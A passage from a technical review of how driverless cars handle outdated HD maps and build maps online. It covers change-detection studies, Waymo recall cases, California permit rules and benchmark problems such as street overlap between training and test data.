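To test the model on real changes, the team compared Nuro's 2020 and 2023 maps and picked places that had changed enough to need new survey data. It then took 1,240 scenes, each 30 seconds long, from the second half of 2023. The model received the 2020 map and the 2023 sensor data and had to produce the 2023 map. A separate test used more than 3,300 scenes with small artificial changes, in places not in the training data.

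The measure was mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how many map elements a model finds and how accurately it places them. The table shows five of about two dozen training settings.

| Changes to the maps used in training | mAP, artificial changes | mAP, real changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.824 |
| Small amounts of every type except warping | 0.993 | 0.857 |
| The same, with position errors of 0.5 m and 0.5° | 0.994 | 0.865 |
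| The same, with whole lines shifted by about 2 m | 0.878 | 0.811 |
| The same, with 80% of lines deleted | 0.601 | 0.607 |

When its training data contained no changes, the model learned to copy the old map. It still scored 0.824 on the real test, because most lines stay the same even in a scene where something has changed. The best model scored 0.865, closing only about 23% of the gap between copying and a perfect score of 1. On artificial changes, the same model closed about 94% of the corresponding gap.

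In Bateman and colleagues' examples, the model redrew many altered driveways and kerbs correctly, but it kept the old map's version where the city had added a median or built a new road. A car most needs the map corrected after large changes like these.

The difference between 0.857 and 0.865 may be partly luck, since the team compared all the settings on the same real scenes, and the best of many results tends to overstate performance. Stronger alterations to the training maps did not solve the problem either, and when those maps were too poor, the model did worse than one that copied the map it was given. The experiment also does not show how well the sensors would have done alone, because the version trained without an old map still received one in the test.

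### More realistic changes

If models learn the wrong patterns from artificial changes, better training data might help. For *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) edited maps by hand to create plausible older versions of real streets. They built on Lambert and Hays' recordings and labelled each change by type, such as a new lane, a removed lane, a different shape or different markings. For testing, they used real outdated maps and drew the correct current maps, which were missing from the original dataset.

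*ArgoTweak* then compared a network trained on its hand-made changes with one trained on changes from a script like that of Lambert and Hays. The network trained on scripted changes was 36.0 percentage points less accurate at detecting real changes than at detecting scripted ones. For the network trained on hand-made changes, the gap was only 3.5 points. This is good evidence that realistic training data make test results more trustworthy. However, the detector's accuracy was still low. The version with the most detailed labels averaged only 64.6% across the types of change, when guessing would give 50%.

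Wild and colleagues also scored changed and unchanged parts of the map separately. On a scale of 0 to 100, the same version scored 78.5 on unchanged elements and 14.0 on changed ones, where it had to get the shape right and also recognize the change. Its overall mAP, which ignores this distinction, was 78.8. The model was mainly good at preserving maps, but a buyer who saw only the overall score could easily think it was good at updating them.

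The same problem affects how to interpret the results of *PriorDrive*, a system from Alibaba's mapping division and Xi'an Jiaotong University. It combines an SD map, an old HD map and maps that cars drew on earlier trips (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2026). On nuScenes, this raised the mAP of an existing online mapping model from 61.5 to 75.8 with the same length of training, and to 80.5 with longer training. Removing the old HD map lowered the 75.8 to 69.3, a bigger drop than from removing either of the other two sources.

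But Zeng and colleagues made the "old" HD map for these tests by shifting each element of the correct map at random, typically by about a metre. Every lane and crosswalk was still there, so the result shows that *PriorDrive* can tolerate misplaced lines, but not whether it can notice a removed crosswalk or a new lane. The usual nuScenes test also includes places that appear in the training data. When Zeng and colleagues tested only on places that were not in the training data, *PriorDrive* scored 42.5, slightly above the best earlier method they listed.

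*PriorDrive* also envisages cars uploading their finished maps for other cars to use. This could spread mistakes as quickly as corrections. If the first car misses the new stop line and uploads the old one, the next car receives the old line as if it had just been confirmed. A shared map therefore needs to record which entries a car observed and which it copied from an earlier map.

### Paying passing cars for fresh data

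A company without a large fleet can pay other people's cars to collect data. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recruiting Heterogeneous Crowdsource Vehicles for Updating a High-definition Map*, worked out when this is worth the money. Their model covers one place and two types of car, and focuses on fast-changing information such as roadworks and fog. The age of the map, δ, grows by one in each time step and returns to one after a successful update. The expected cost of one step is

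β · (1 − Q) · δ² + (1 − β) · expected payment

where Q is the chance of getting usable data and β sets how much freshness matters compared with money. Because age is squared, an old map costs much more than a slightly old one.

In one example, a car with basic sensors costs 2 units and supplies usable data 60% of the time, while a better car costs 2.5 units and succeeds 70% of the time. A usable report therefore costs an average of 3.3 units from the basic car and 3.6 from the better one. If each type passes in half of the time steps, the chance of an update in any step is 30% with basic cars alone, 35% with better cars alone and 54.5% with both. The best policy is to pay nobody while the map is fresh, then recruit basic cars, then better ones, and finally both as the map gets older.

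In simulations, this policy cost 47% less on average than always recruiting both types, and up to 19% less than an earlier pricing method that ignored differences between sensors. Ye and colleagues did not test it on real roads. Their cost depends only on the map's age, so the company would pay for new data even if nothing had changed. Stop lines and lanes often stay the same for years, so it would make more sense to spend the money where cars have already reported a mismatch.

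### What California requires

To deploy driverless cars in California, a company also needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the rules for this permit, several of which are relevant to keeping maps current. The maker must identify its cars' operational design domain and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. If the cars use a map to recognize the domain's boundary, an error in the map could cause the maker to break this rule.

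The maker must also describe a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the system is safe. It has to cover the safety of the intended function and operational safety, among other subjects. For a car that depends on an HD map, a convincing one would have to explain how the company finds changes in the road, how long it takes to update the map and what the car does in the meantime.

For most driverless cars, the rules require at least 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads throughout the intended domain. At Argo AI's rate, a car would meet about 150 changed tiles over that distance. That is enough to reveal a common weakness in handling outdated maps, but too few to show that dangerous failures are rare. A maker applying for a Level 4 system must also submit a summary of every vehicle immobilization in the previous 12 months. A company whose cars stop at every suspected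 change would have to report the ones that got stuck.

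## What happens when the map is wrong or out of date

A car that relies on a map can go wrong in four ways. The map may have been wrong from the start, the road may have changed permanently since the survey, or it may have changed for a few hours or weeks. The map may also be right while the car has the wrong position on it. Any of these can make a car stop a metre past the stop line, but they need different fixes.

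### Four kinds of failure

Map errors come from the survey or the labelling. The mapmaker may have drawn the stop line a metre too far forward, or mixed up the rules for a left-turn arrow with those for the round lights beside it. The car may still drive smoothly, because its plan fits the map, while making the same mistake on every trip.

A permanent change, such as a repainted junction, leaves the map out of date. A car that relies only on the map will stop at the old stop line, while one that also uses its cameras may brake for the old line and then again for the new one.

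Temporary changes include roadworks, floods and police directing traffic by hand. A car may follow its mapped lane past a closure sign, or stop in front of cones that a human driver would steer around.

When localization fails, the whole map seems to shift. If the car's estimated position is a metre too far back, it stops a metre late, turns a metre late and looks for traffic lights in slightly the wrong part of the image. It may also swerve when it suddenly corrects the estimate.

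All the features shift together in this failure, so software can recognize it by comparing groups of features, as Hasberg and colleagues' method does. To tell a map error from a change in the road, the company needs older recordings or reports from other cars.

| Failure | Which cars go wrong | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map error | All that rely on the entry | When the company releases the map | When the company corrects the map |
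| Permanent change | All that rely on the entry | When the road changes | When the company corrects the map |
| Temporary change | Those that pass while it lasts | When the work or event begins | When the road returns to normal |
| Localization failure | Often a single car, or several where landmarks are scarce | When the position estimate drifts or jumps | When the car finds its position again |

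### The utility pole in Phoenix

Recall reports are some of the best public records of such failures. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it, and this is called a recall even if the fix is only new software. Waymo writes its own reports, and it left the field for the defect's cause blank in both its 2024 report and its June 2026 report. The evidence about causes therefore comes from its descriptions of the defects and remedies.

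On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface | The map |
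| The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score" | Perception |
| The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover | Planning |
| Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away | The surroundings |

Waymo does not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. If so, the sensors detected the pole but the software misjudged it. Both the map and perception were therefore at fault, and Waymo told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue".

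The missing edge looks like a map error, because Waymo does not mention any change to the alley, and part of its remedy was to add the edge so that the map met its own specifications near poles. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a self-driving safety blog, suggests that the car would have had no trouble driving down the middle of the alley. The danger arose when it pulled over into an area that looked safe on the map. Waymo's report does not explain how a low damage score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests, a question the post also raises.

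Waymo changed both the software and the map. It began updating the map on the day of the crash. All 672 affected cars had the new software by 3 June and the new map by 6 June. The report therefore lists the software and the map as separate defective components. In contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit chains and gates, describes the recalled equipment only as software.

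### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars, all able to drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which cars entered freeway work zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

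Waymo says the software failed to recognize the work zone (a perception failure), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning failure), or both. For example, a planner that assigns a penalty of 10 to entering a coned-off lane and 20 to staying behind a hazard will drive between the cones even if it has detected every one of them. The report does not specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

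Waymo does not mention the map in its account of the defect, and the filing gives no grounds for blaming the map. The stored map may well have shown the lanes as open, but a map made in advance can't be expected to include temporary changes such as cones that a crew put out that night.

The report is less clear about advance information. The Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy included "operational changes" to identify planned work zones and reduce the risk of entering them. These may have involved a map layer or a list of roads to avoid, but the report does not give details.

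The new software was also meant to recognize work zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported on 30 July that service had resumed after a two-month pause. The cars may have returned in stages, which would explain why the dates differ.

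The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

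California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order will stand until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country too. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

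On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, for 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported at the end of the month that Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect, which again concerns recognizing and avoiding closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

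The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Eleven incidents among thousands of cars could be a higher or lower rate than before, depending on how many freeway miles the cars drove.

Neither the 2024 report nor the June 2026 report describes a car that misjudged its position on a correct map. This doesn't show that such localization failures are rare, because a brief one may be visible only as a late stop or a swerve.

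### Giving the sensors priority

The simplest safeguard is for the car to rely on its sensors whenever they conflict with the map. This works well when lidar detects a barrier across a mapped lane, but badly when a truck hides a stop line that the map correctly shows.

A more cautious rule is to treat a place as blocked if either the map or the sensors show an obstacle. If each independently misses 1% of obstacles, together they miss only 0.01%. But this rule also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly reports an obstacle 1% of the time, the car reacts to a false one about 2% of the time.

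Neither rule would have prevented the pole crash, because the map did not mark an edge there and the perception system rated the pole as nearly harmless. Giving the sensors priority would not have helped the cars that failed to recognize a work zone either, since their software had detected nothing that contradicted the map.

### Closing roads to the fleet

A company can also use the map to keep its cars away from dangerous places. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed, but kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes this to how the car responded to the flood it had detected, and does not list the map as a cause.

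As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes on the same day to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

A company can quickly close a road to its cars because it doesn't need to understand the failure first. But it has to know where the danger is, and roadworks can appear on any freeway, so Waymo closed all freeways to its cars. This made passengers' rides longer. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow cross-city rides before Waymo's cars could use freeways.

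Brad Templeton, a writer and consultant on driverless cars, argues that cars should rarely meet unexpected road changes. In *Industry expert explains why autonomous cars need a map*, an interview on the website of HERE, which sells maps, he says that most road changes are planned and announced in advance. He adds that only the first car to reach a changed road has to handle it with an outdated map, because that car can upload what it finds for the others.

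Waymo's experience shows what this argument leaves out. The Phoenix closures were planned, yet six cars drove into them. On Route 101, the first car's arrival did not keep the next two out. Sharing information helps only after a car has noticed the problem. If each car notices it with probability q, and a warning reaches the others at once, the expected number of cars that drive in before the first detection is

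(1 − q) / q

The average is 0.1 cars at q = 0.9 and 4 cars at q = 0.2. The formula assumes that each car's chance of noticing is independent of the others', which may not be true of cars with the same software.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down gives the software more time to identify what is ahead. With gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 210 metres to stop from 105 km/h and about 95 metres from 70 km/h. But slowing is useful only if the software can also bring the car to a stop when necessary, which it did not do in the flood. Stopping on a freeway can also be dangerous, because the traffic behind may be moving at full speed.

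Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped, such as one facing an ambiguous set of cones. They are much less useful to a moving car, which at 105 km/h covers about 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. Waymo's June remedy expanded remote assistance for cars that had already entered a work zone, so it limits the consequences of a mistake more than it prevents one. The backlog during the December 2025 power cut also showed that remote assistance can fail when many cars need it at once.

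An instruction from a person on the street can be as short-lived as a cone. Alongside the freeway recall, Waymo filed another about intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then lost sight of them. The car then has to remember the last instruction, because the mapped traffic light may signal the opposite.

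### Does a car that can check its map still need one?

All these safeguards depend on somebody or something noticing that the map doesn't match the road, which leads to an argument against HD maps. To notice that a stop line has moved, a car has to see where the line is now. If it can do that for every line, kerb and sign, it already knows the layout of the road and could drive without the map.

The usual reply is that checking a known layout is easier than inferring an unknown one. Suppose a worn stop line could be at any of 100 places along an approach. The software scores each place on how much it looks like a line. The scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the real line adds 3 to the score where it is.

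A car without a map has to test all 100 places. To keep the total risk of a false detection near 1%, it can accept only scores above about 3.7, so it finds the real line 24% of the time. A car with a correct map tests one place, so it can accept scores above 2.3 and finds the line 75% of the time. If it is unsure of its position and has to test three places, it still finds the line about 61% of the time.

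This advantage disappears when the road has something that the map lacks. A car can check a mapped stop line by looking in one place, but it has to search the whole approach for a new one, just as it would without a map. The same is true of new closure signs and cones. The model that Bateman and colleagues tested also missed additions, keeping the old layout where the city had built a new road or median.

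A map can also be useful before the car can check it, even if the car would eventually detect every error. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can't see a stop line until it is 20 metres away. Without a map, it has to brake at about 4.8 metres per second squared, even if it reacts instantly. With a map, it can start braking gently 48 metres away and confirm the line as it gets closer.

The argument also assumes a car that notices every error, and real detectors miss many. A fairer comparison is between a car that uses a map with an imperfect detector and one that always infers the road for itself. Suppose the first car follows the map unless its detector raises an alarm, and then relies on its own inference. It makes fewer mistakes than the second car if, approximately,

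s · m + f · e < e

Here, s is the share of tiles where the map is stale, m is the share of stale tiles that the detector misses, f is its false-alarm rate, and e is the share of tiles where the car would misread the road without a map.

Given Argo AI's rate of stale tiles and the error rates of Lambert and Hays' best network, the map helps any car that would misread the road more than about once every 1,400 km without it. If only one stale tile in ten could cause a dangerous mistake, the map helps any car that would dangerously misread the road more than once every 14,000 km without it.

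Driverless cars need to do much better than either figure. The critics therefore have a point, because a very capable car could be worse off if it relied on an outdated map and had only a weak detector to catch changes. But such a car could use its own view of the road as the detector, and would then miss far fewer changes. The map would be a second source of information, and most serious mistakes would happen only if both sources failed in the same place.

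That protection is strongest when the map and the car's sensor system fail independently, which is not guaranteed. If similar models label the map and interpret the sensor data, both might fail to recognize an unusual pole in an alley.

The evidence for the reply is therefore indirect. A mapped position greatly narrows the search for a traffic light, but this only shows that a map helps a car find something that is still there. A direct test would send the same car over the same changed roads with and without its old map and count the dangerous mistakes. Neither Lambert and Hays nor Bateman and colleagues made that comparison.

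## Building the map from sensors while driving

An outdated map would matter much less if a car could reliably map the lanes from its own sensors. This approach, called online mapping, has improved quickly since 2021, but its published scores need careful reading because for years researchers tested their models mostly on streets that were also in the training data.

Most of this research uses the recorded drives in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and covers only lane dividers, road boundaries and the outlines of pedestrian crossings. Even a system with a perfect score would produce a map that lacks much of what an HD map holds, such as stop lines, speed limits and which traffic lights apply to which lanes.

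### From pixels to lines

*HDMapNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) set out the steps that most later models follow. A neural network first turns each of six camera images into a grid of features, numbers that describe what each part of the image looks like. The model then has to move these features into a single view from above, which is difficult because a photograph doesn't show how far away anything is. For each camera, a small network learns from examples how to combine features from the whole image to fill in a flat patch of ground. The software then uses each camera's position and direction on the car to place the six patches in one view.

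Lidar makes this step easier because every return already has a position in three dimensions. HDMapNet divides the ground into small cells and summarizes the returns in the column above each cell. It then combines the camera and lidar features for each cell.

For each cell in the view from above, another network predicts what kind of line it contains, which other cells belong to the same line, and which way the line runs. Hand-written rules group the cells, remove duplicates and join neighbouring cells into lines.

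Li and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true cells, as a percentage of the area that either covers. Cameras scored higher than lidar on lane dividers, which are mostly paint (40.6 against 26.7), but lower on road boundaries, which often have a raised kerb (39.5 against 44.6). With both sensors, the model scored 46.1 on dividers and 56.0 on boundaries.

Later models output lines directly. *MapGCLR* (2026) explains that VectorMapNet predicted each line step by step, while MapTR, which Liao, Chen and colleagues released in 2022, predicted all the lines at once. A model like MapTR starts with a fixed number of empty slots, often 50. For each slot, it searches the view from above for evidence of one line, then outputs a type, a confidence and a list of points, usually 20. During training, an algorithm pairs each true line with the slot that fits it best, which discourages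 the model from drawing the same line twice.

MapTR also solved a problem with the order of the points. The outline of a crossing has no natural first point, so a model could draw it perfectly and still be marked wrong if the training data started at another corner. MapTR accepts every equivalent order. A closed outline of 20 points has 40, because it can start at any point and run in either direction. *Learning Global Representation from Queries for Vectorized HD Map Construction* (2025) credits this idea with more accurate shapes and more stable training.

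Several later improvements came from using earlier video frames. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) carries information over from those frames, and *MapTracker* (2024) follows each line from one frame to the next. Others changed how the system represents the view from above. *GaussianMap* (2026) replaces the fixed cells of that view with 20,000 movable blobs that can gather where the lines are.

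*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes the grid, since lines cover only about 4% of the mapped area in nuScenes. Its model compresses the camera images into 1,200 sets of numbers, compared with 20,000 cells in some earlier models, and draws about 19 maps a second on one graphics card. It also works without the cameras' mounting positions. Adding large errors to those positions did not change its score on nuScenes, while the score of MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, fell from 26.7 to as low as 7.5. However, a car with a different camera layout would presumably need a newly trained model.

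### What counts as a correct line

The usual measure of a line's accuracy is the Chamfer distance. The software places points along the predicted line P and the true line T. For each point on P it finds the distance to the nearest point on T, and averages the results:

D(P→T) = (1/|P|) · Σ min ‖p − t‖

Here |P| is the number of points on P, the sum runs over those points, and the minimum is over all points t on T. The software then does the same from T to P, which penalizes a prediction that covers only part of the true line. The Chamfer distance is the average of the two results:

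CD = [D(P→T) + D(T→P)] / 2

Li and colleagues' formula adds the two one-way values without halving the sum. However, the caption of their results table describes an average, and the listed distances lie between the two values.

A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance to a true line is below a threshold. To calculate average precision for one type of line, the software ranks the predictions by confidence. It then finds the precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, at the points where the model has found 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the true lines:

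AP = (1/10) · Σ precision at recall r, for r = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0

The usual test repeats this for thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and averages the three results. Averaging again over the three types of line gives the mAP, which researchers usually multiply by 100.

Suppose a street has four lane dividers, and the model draws one line for each. In order of confidence, the lines have Chamfer distances of 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 metres.

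| Threshold | Correct lines | Share of true lines found | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 | 25% | 0.2 |
| 1.0 m | 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 m | 3 | 75% | 0.7 |

The average is 0.47, or 47 on the usual scale, although only one of the four lines is within half a metre of its true position.

A car usually has less room to spare in its lane than the error these thresholds allow. The largest passenger vehicles have 0.75 metres on each side in a motorway lane and 0.45 metres in a narrow local one. If the model drew the left edge of the lane correctly and the right edge 1.4 metres too far out, the right edge would still count as correct at the 1.5-metre threshold, but a car aiming for the middle of the drawn lane would be 0.7 metres off-centre. It would be 5 cm from the true edge on the motorway and 25 cm over it on the local road. If both edges were 1.4 metres off in the same direction, the car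 would be 65 cm over the line even on the motorway.

Such a line fails at the two tighter thresholds and gets only partial credit. Even the tightest threshold, half a metre, is loose for steering. Wijaya and colleagues cite an analysis of vehicle geometry in which an HD map must be accurate to within 32 cm in the basic case. Li and colleagues originally used thresholds of 20 cm, 50 cm and 1 metre. One simple method in their comparison scored 17.0 at 1 metre but only 2.1 at 20 cm. Later researchers dropped the 20 cm threshold and added one at 1.5 metres.

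Averaging along the line can also hide a local error. If a 60-metre road edge is mapped exactly for 50 metres but is three metres off for the last ten, its Chamfer distance is only about half a metre, even though the car might have to turn in those last ten metres.

A stricter test draws the predicted and true lines as shapes and measures how much they overlap. On this test, *PredMapNet* (2026) reports nuScenes scores of 24.3 for MapTR and 36.7 for MapTRv2. Their scores on the ordinary test are 50.3 and 61.5.

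### Streets the models had already seen

Scores on the usual tests have more than tripled since 2021. According to *GaussianMap*, HDMapNet scored 23.0 and MapTR 50.3 on nuScenes using cameras alone. MapLightning, also using only cameras, reached 77.7 in October 2026. On Argoverse 2, the three models scored 18.8, 61.3 and 78.0. Adding lidar still helps, raising GaussianMap's score from 70.5 to 78.3 on nuScenes and from 70.1 to 79.0 on Argoverse 2.

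*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) showed that such scores are inflated. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples were less than 5 metres from a training sample, as were 41.9% in Argoverse 2. The recordings cover only about 5 and 17 square kilometres respectively, so the cars often drove the same streets more than once. The datasets' creators had separated the training and test recordings by time, which works for detecting vehicles and pedestrians because they move. Lanes don't move, so a model can recognize a street and reproduce the lanes it learned there.

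Lilja and colleagues divided the data again so that the training and test samples came from different streets in the same cities. After retraining, MapTRv2's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Across all the models that draw lines, the average drop was more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. Scores fell further when the test streets were in cities absent from the training data, with MapTRv2 averaging 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

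Their other results point to memorization as the cause. With the original division, MapTR correctly drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the images, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. It could draw neither after the team separated the streets. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original test but by no more than 0.7 on the separated one.

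The table gives camera-only scores that Zheng and colleagues collected for both divisions of the data. Most of the original scores come from each model's own paper, and training times differ, so leakage may not fully explain every drop.

| Model | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, separated | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 32.7 |
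| MapTR | 50.3 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 26.1 | 70.3 | 50.7 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

MapTracker beat MapTRv2 by nearly 15 points on the original nuScenes test, but by less than one point when the test streets were separate from the training streets. MapLightning scored only slightly higher than MapTracker on the original test but clearly higher on new streets. The original test was therefore a poor guide to which methods were real improvements.

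Yuan and colleagues had warned of bias in these tests a few months before Lilja and colleagues did, and had proposed their own way of separating the streets. Many researchers now use one of the two methods. *MapTCL* (2026) and MapLightning use separated streets as their main test, and *D2HDMap* warns that overlap inflates scores. PredMapNet scores 76.9 and 77.3 on the original tests, but 42.1 and 71.2 on separated streets. But some results still come from the original division, including GaussianMap's in June 2026.

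The nuScenes data split from Lilja and colleagues is harder than the one from Yuan and colleagues. MapTracker scores 27.5 on the first and 40.3 on the second. A buyer comparing two models therefore has to check that both were scored on the same split.

The leak also shows roughly how much knowing a street in advance helps a car. A taxi company can train its model on every street in its service area, so its results there may be closer to the higher scores. But the model would then contain a kind of prior map and could draw a lane that the city had since removed. Correcting one stop line would also be harder than in an ordinary HD map, because the model has no separate entry for it.

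### Distance

The standard test covers a rectangle of 60 by 30 metres around the car. It extends only 30 metres ahead, which is too short for a gentle stop from 50 km/h. Some researchers also test a rectangle of 100 by 50 metres, which extends 50 metres ahead. That is just enough for a gentle stop from 50 km/h, but less than a quarter of the distance needed at 105 km/h.

Distance is a problem because the road surface looks compressed in a camera image. For a camera at height h above flat ground, one pixel at distance d covers a length of road of about

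d² / (f · h)

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 metres, a pixel covers about 8 cm of road at 15 metres, 30 cm at 30 metres and 83 cm at 50 metres. At 100 metres it covers 3.3 metres, which is longer than many crossings are wide. Models often shrink the images first to save time. MapLightning halves the width and height of nuScenes images, which doubles these lengths.

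Scores fall accordingly. The table uses Yuan and colleagues' separation of the streets, with results that Zheng and colleagues list.

| Model | nuScenes, 30 m ahead | nuScenes, 50 m ahead | Argoverse 2, 30 m ahead | Argoverse 2, 50 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMapNet | 33.9 | 23.0 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| MapTracker | 40.3 | 36.2 | 71.3 | 64.8 |
| MapLightning | 45.8 | 42.1 | 74.1 | 67.2 |

These figures probably understate the problem. The larger rectangle includes the smaller one, so the easy area near the car raises the score. The longer test can also be more lenient. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres for it.

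In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the DAMap model's score fell from 39.4 at the shorter range to 30.0 at the longer one, even though it uses lidar as well as cameras. Part of this drop may be because the team trained the long-range version for less than a quarter as long.

### Hidden road

Parked cars, trucks and queues hide parts of the road at any distance. MapTCL measured the effect on nuScenes scenes with moving objects within 5 metres of the car. StreamMapNet scored 29.5 on those scenes and 35.2 on the whole test. MapTCL's training method raised both scores, to 32.4 and 38.9, but left a gap of about the same size. Some of that gap may come from street layouts, which are often complicated in busy places.

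Using earlier camera frames helps map a hidden part of the road if the car saw it a moment before, but not if it was already hidden when the car arrived. On nuScenes, with separate streets for training and testing, MapLightning scored 30.1 from the current frame alone. Its best score was 35.3, with three earlier frames, which cover only the last second and a half. With five earlier frames the score dropped to 33.7, perhaps because old images dilute the current one.

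Partly hidden lines also tend to flicker as the view changes, and a car that steered by a flickering lane edge could swerve even if the edge was right most of the time. *PredMapNet* reports that MapTRv2's score on the original nuScenes test falls from 61.5 to 41.7 under C-mAP, a measure that accounts for the map's consistency over time. The score of the PredMapNet model, which stores earlier lines and predicts where they will appear next, falls only from 76.9 to 69.7.

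### Help from cheaper maps and earlier drives

An SD map can show that the road bends or divides beyond the cameras' view. Stored observations from earlier drives can add more detail, including parts of the road that a truck is currently blocking.

Zeng and colleagues compared several such aids, using the same measure of overlap as Li and colleagues. HDMapNet scored 32.9 without help. P-MapNet, which adds an SD map, scored 36.8, and a method that builds up a stored map over many trips scored 37.1. Zeng and colleagues' own system, PriorDrive, scored 40.1, but it also uses an old HD map. In the mAP tests described earlier, removing that map reduced its gain by nearly half.

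These gains are useful, but an SD map can't make up for a weak model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on separated nuScenes streets, SDTagNet, which adds OpenStreetMap data to the camera images, scored 25.8, while MapTracker scored 40.3 without any map. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SD map.

Satellite images helped more. Kim and colleagues' ReSMap draws one view from the cameras and another from a stored satellite image. At each spot, it weights the two by the confidence of their predictions:

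F = (r_cam · F_cam + r_sat · F_sat) / (r_cam + r_sat)

F_cam and F_sat are the features from the camera and the satellite image, and r_cam and r_sat are their confidences, from 0 to 1. If a truck hides a crossing and the confidences are 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the satellite image, the satellite image supplies 80% of the combined features. ReSMap scored 54.9 on separated nuScenes streets and nearly the same, 54.7, at the longer range.

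The team also blacked out all six cameras. MapTracker's score fell from 40.3 to 0.1, while a version of ReSMap that does not use earlier frames fell only from 47.3 to 40.1. With only a satellite image, ReSMap therefore did about as well as MapTracker did with working cameras. ReSMap had an advantage in this test because it was the only model trained with missing data.

A satellite image is also a kind of prior map, and it too may show the road as it was before the last repainting. Trees, tunnels and tall buildings can also hide the lanes from above. The test images were closely aligned with the car's true position, which would be harder to achieve in traffic. A car that uses satellite images doesn't need surveyed lane edges, but it still needs accurate localization and reasonably recent images.

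### Does a better online map lead to better driving?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether better online maps help predict where other vehicles will go. They trained the same prediction method separately on maps from four models, using recorded nuScenes drives. The maps include uncertainty estimates, and adding these lowered their mAP. The errors in the table compare the best of several predicted paths with the vehicle's real path.

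| Source of the map | Map score (mAP) | Average error | Error at the end of the path | Paths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMapNet | 10.9 | 0.440 m | 0.981 m | 14.1% |
| MapTR | 12.2 | 0.432 m | 0.952 m | 12.9% |
| MapTRv2 | 18.0 | 0.435 m | 0.958 m | 12.7% |
| MapLightning | 32.4 | 0.406 m | 0.914 m | 11.7% |

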